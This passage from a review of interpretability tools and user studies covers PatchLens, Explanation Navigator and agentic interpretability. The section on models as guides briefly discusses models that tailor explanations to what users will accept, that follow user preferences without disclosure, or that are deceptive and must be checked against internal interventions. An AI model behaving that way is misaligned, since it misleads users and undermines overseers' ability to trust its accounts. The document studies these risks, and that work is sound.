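After their workshop with philosophy students, Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, which lets beginners run the logit lens and activation patching in a web browser. It displays a prompt as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. In one example with Llama-3.1-70B, the cell for the Eiffel Tower at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third. Dragging it onto the same layer of the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

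The trial had 61 participants with no formal background in AI. Of these, 32 followed a guided activity in PatchLens, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of the parts of GPT-2. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. Sessions lasted about an hour.

PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The result is consistent with a clear advantage for Transformer Explainer or no difference, but not with a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question. The trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

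Some of the gap may come from vocabulary. The answers to one question all referred to the model's "weights" (its parameters), a term that Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens activity doesn't. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91.

The participants also rated how well they could explain each topic. The two groups gave similar ratings, 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer, but PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for Transformer Explainer users. After conversion to the same scale, PatchLens users' ratings were higher than their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic for Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but an illusion of explanatory depth would produce this pattern.

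The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. But the PatchLens tutorial suggested that users try their own prompt, and the tool displays nothing until it has one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people explore more because they can see or change a model's internal activity.

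Many of the new prompts also copied the form of the tutorial's prompts. One tutorial prompt refers to a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that the model has access only to the text it is given. Three people wrote their own versions, including one about a favourite pet. Fourteen built arithmetic patterns like those in the tutorial. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that whether people explore depends less on what they can do with a tool than on the questions they have learned to ask from using it.

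Nobody checked whether the users drew correct conclusions from their experiments. PatchLens patches one layer and one token in one pair of prompts, so seeing "Rome" change to "Paris" doesn't show that the same layer matters for other landmarks. Some people also couldn't tell whether a patch had worked. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Unfamiliar terms drew complaints from 45% of Transformer Explainer users and about 10% of PatchLens users. Transformer Explainer users also rated the work slightly more demanding, with a median of 8 out of 10 against 7.

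The participants took the knowledge test only once, straight after using the tools. The trial therefore can't show how much either group learned or what they remembered a week later.

### Interaction without measurable learning

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) assigned 605 people to an interactive article, a PDF version of it or no material, on one of four topics. The interactive article about language models let readers hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model predicted in its place, and change the rest of the sentence to see whether the predictions changed. This is a small counterfactual experiment, similar to renaming max and min.

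Participants answered questions about risks in realistic AI scenarios before and after this stage. Scores on the language model questions fell somewhat in all three groups. The interactive group's ratings of their own AI literacy nevertheless rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, and the PDF group's rose by 0.15.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp than the other topics because their behaviour is probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suspect that the problem was how the article represented the model, not the subject itself. Neither explanation accounts for the people who read nothing and still scored lower the second time. A simpler possibility is that the second set of questions was harder. If so, the lower scores don't show that the article confused readers, but there is still no sign that it taught them anything.

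The combined results for all four topics were not much better. After adjustment for earlier scores, the PDF group finished 1 percentage point below the interactive group, and the group with no material finished 4 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. The paper's abstract is more positive because it relies on improvements within the interactive group, but the group with no material also improved on some topics. On how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, for example, the interactive group's score rose from 53% to 67%, and the score of the group with no material rose from 46% to 58%.

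The test questions may also have failed to detect some learning. They covered problems such as choosing a remedy for a biased recruitment system, and a reader could have understood how a model fills in a missing word without getting any better at those problems.

### Pointing out what an explanation can't answer

The credit-card interviews showed that people answer questions an explanation doesn't cover by guessing how it works. In response, Xuan and colleagues built Explanation Navigator, a chat system that sits beside an explanation and handles each question in four steps:

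1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with a record of what the displayed explanation is for, how the software produces it and what it can't establish.
3. If the question is out of scope, it explains why.
4. It then runs a method that can answer the question and shows the result next to the original explanation.

For example, if someone looking at ICE curves asks which factor is most important, the system explains why the curves can't show this and then displays an importance chart. A language model interprets the questions and words the replies, but ordinary software calculates the values in the charts.

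Xuan and colleagues tested the system with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. The model being explained was the small credit-scoring network from the interviews, not a language model. Each participant saw either importance charts or ICE charts. One group had only the chart and a short note about what it showed. A second group could also use a version of the chat that stopped after the third step, so it explained the limits but offered no other explanation. A third group had the full system.

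Participants practised on two applicants, and those with a chat had to ask at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chat. The chart contained the answers to four of these questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Chart only | Limits explained | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
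| Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE chart | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly, importance chart | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The full system raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 37 percentage points for importance charts and by 44 for ICE charts. These large gains lasted at least until the test, when the chat was no longer available. Scores on the answerable questions rose too, so the training didn't merely make people more likely to choose "cannot tell", which was the correct answer to the six unanswerable questions.

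The paper's overall accuracies for the importance chart don't match the figures in its table. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the table's figures would give 44.3% for the chart-only group and 71.6% for the full system, but the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. There is probably an error, but it is much smaller than the differences between the groups.

The group with only a chart spent about 10 minutes on the whole study and the two chat groups spent about 16, so some of the chat groups' improvement could come from extra time and practice. The comparison between the two chat groups is fairer, because they spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions. It suggests that people understand an explanation's limits better when they also see what a suitable answer looks like. No group received a second explanation without a statement of the first one's limits,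 so the trial can't show whether both parts are necessary. The interviews suggest that they are, but only nine people took part.

The test also closely resembled the training. The system's records included common misreadings from the interviews, and most test questions were of the same types as the interview questions. Participants may have learned a few specific rules, such as "ICE curves don't show importance", without learning to ask what conclusions an unfamiliar explanation can support. A test with a third type of chart would show whether they had learned this more general skill.

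People who saw the importance chart with only an explanation of its limits rated it as less detailed than people who saw the chart alone, even though the chart was the same. The full system removed this drawback. A company that judged its explanations by customer ratings might therefore remove a statement of limits that was working.

Applying the system to a language model would be much harder. For the credit network, the researchers could list in advance what each chart can't establish. But users of a language model can ask about any text, and often no method can answer their questions. If someone asked why parameter names affect Gemma so strongly, the system could say that the renaming experiment doesn't show why, but it would have no second explanation to offer.

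### When the model is the guide

Explanation Navigator uses a language model to explain a different, simpler model. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier chat systems that Xuan and colleagues cite, instead lets users examine a language model itself. They do this in conversation, through both interpretability tools and the model's own explanations, which are different kinds of evidence. If a user asks why Gemma gave the range 2 to 9, one reply might contain scores calculated for each word and the next might contain new text that Gemma wrote about itself. A user who reads both in the same chat window could easily trust them equally.

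Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a conversation in which the model forms a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to offer help without being asked. The aim is for the user to understand the model better in return. They call this agentic interpretability and contrast it with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

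In the running example, such a guide might detect that a user has never heard of Math.random() and explain that first. With an experienced programmer, it could skip this step and suggest renaming the parameters. Kim and colleagues argue that a model without a representation of its user has to either guess what to explain or explain everything, which is inefficient for complicated subjects. This seems right, because a doctor and an engineer read the same explanation differently.

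The proposal's examples are hypothetical. In one, a model trained on the full history of a project, including its failed experiments and the developers' discussions, suggests hypotheses and points out patterns they have missed. In another, a chess model teaches a player a concept that no human has discovered, using puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability.

One objection is that the result depends on the path of the conversation. If a user chooses among three follow-up questions at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 possible conversations, before counting any randomness in the model's replies. Two auditors could question the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes controlled comparisons and reproducible results very hard. They suggest using language models in place of some users, but Hong and Roth's results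 show how far such substitutes can differ from people.

Unlike a chart or a list of features, a conversation also leaves no single result for other people to examine. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. That would give people a document to discuss, but its claims would be no better supported than those in the conversation. To repeat the work, an auditor would need the prompts, edits and counts behind each claim.

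A more serious objection is that the guide may be confidently wrong, as the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained often were when they explained their own answers. In a conversation, one false claim can influence every later question. The user may also take the guide's consistency as confirmation, but each reply draws on the earlier ones, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Another risk is that a guide could use its picture of the user's beliefs to give the explanation that the user will find easiest to accept. Similarly, the models in Gema and colleagues' tests sometimes followed a user's preferences without saying so. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

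They also accept that the approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviours if it is deceptive. For high-stakes safety work, they think inspective methods are a better fit. But they suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

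Contradictions found this way would be useful warnings, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal deception, since an honest but mistaken account could also contradict the evidence. Consistency would be weak evidence that the account was true, because incompatible accounts can pass the same interventions, as they did in the XOR network.

It is also unclear whether a guide would make people rely on a model more or less. The Explanation Navigator trial measured how well people understood a chart, not whether they accepted wrong predictions. Three studies that Lincroft and colleagues cite come closer to measuring reliance, but they tested teaching sessions rather than conversational explanations. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a chatbot works didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues found that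 a two-hour workshop made students better at judging answers, and Vu and colleagues found that a warning-based lesson led students to verify more. A guide that always replies fluently could well increase overreliance, as the explanations from the fictitious system Theta did, but only a trial that includes wrong explanations could test this.

### What a working tool needs

No tool in these trials meets all of the requirements below. Each requirement addresses a specific failure found in the trials or the earlier experiments. The example of renaming max and min shows what each requirement would involve for a language model.

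A tool has to state the scope of an explanation when a user asks about something outside it. In the Explanation Navigator trial, even the chart-only group had a note about what the chart communicated, but it recognised fewer than a third of the unanswerable questions. For the renaming result, the tool would store the model version, the script, the names tried and the number of responses. If a user asked whether Gemma also misreads the names of database columns, the tool could reply that no experiment has covered this and offer to run one. It should also be able to say when the answer to a question is not known.

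Users need a causal test that they can run themselves. Experiments on the input helped AI investigators most, and they work even on closed commercial models. The PatchLens trial shows that beginners can operate even an internal intervention after some guidance, but the tool shows them only one result at a time. A better version would sample the original prompt, the edited prompt and a prompt with an unrelated edit 30 times each, for a total of 90 responses, and report the rate for each prompt. It should also indicate when a difference may be chance, as with a fall from 15 errors in 30 to 10, unlike a fall from 26 to 1.

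People also need help choosing what to look at. A workshop participant produced more graphs than anyone could read, and AI investigators did much better when a second model wrote varied prompts for them. But suggestions can also narrow a search. PatchLens users often reused the tutorial's patterns, and ready-made summaries led some AI investigators to pursue the wrong behaviour. At least one suggestion should therefore be an experiment that could prove the user's current explanation wrong. For example, someone who thinks Gemma added incorrectly should see the option to rename the parameters while keeping the arithmetic the same.

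The tool should ask the user to predict each result before displaying it. In three of the trials, people's sense of how well they understood was a poor guide to how well they did. In Zhao and colleagues' study, self-ratings rose while scores on the same topic fell. PatchLens users rated themselves about as highly as a group that answered more questions correctly. In the Explanation Navigator trial, the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the charts to understand, although recognition of unanswerable questions ranged from 16% to 66%. A record of their predictions would make it harder for users to misjudge their understanding. For example, a user who has learned that names suggesting a range cause Gemma's error could predict the effect of ten new pairs of names, and the tool could compare the user's score with that of people who had seen only the original conversation.

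Finally, developers have to test the tool with its intended users, on the task those users need to do. Undergraduates checking school arithmetic can't stand in for auditors who need to know how often a fault occurs, or for programmers trying to find its cause. The test should include some false explanations, to find out whether users reject them, and enough true ones to measure false alarms. The comparison group should have the same model, the same amount of time and an ordinary text box. In AuditBench, several elaborate tools did no better than an ordinary text box.
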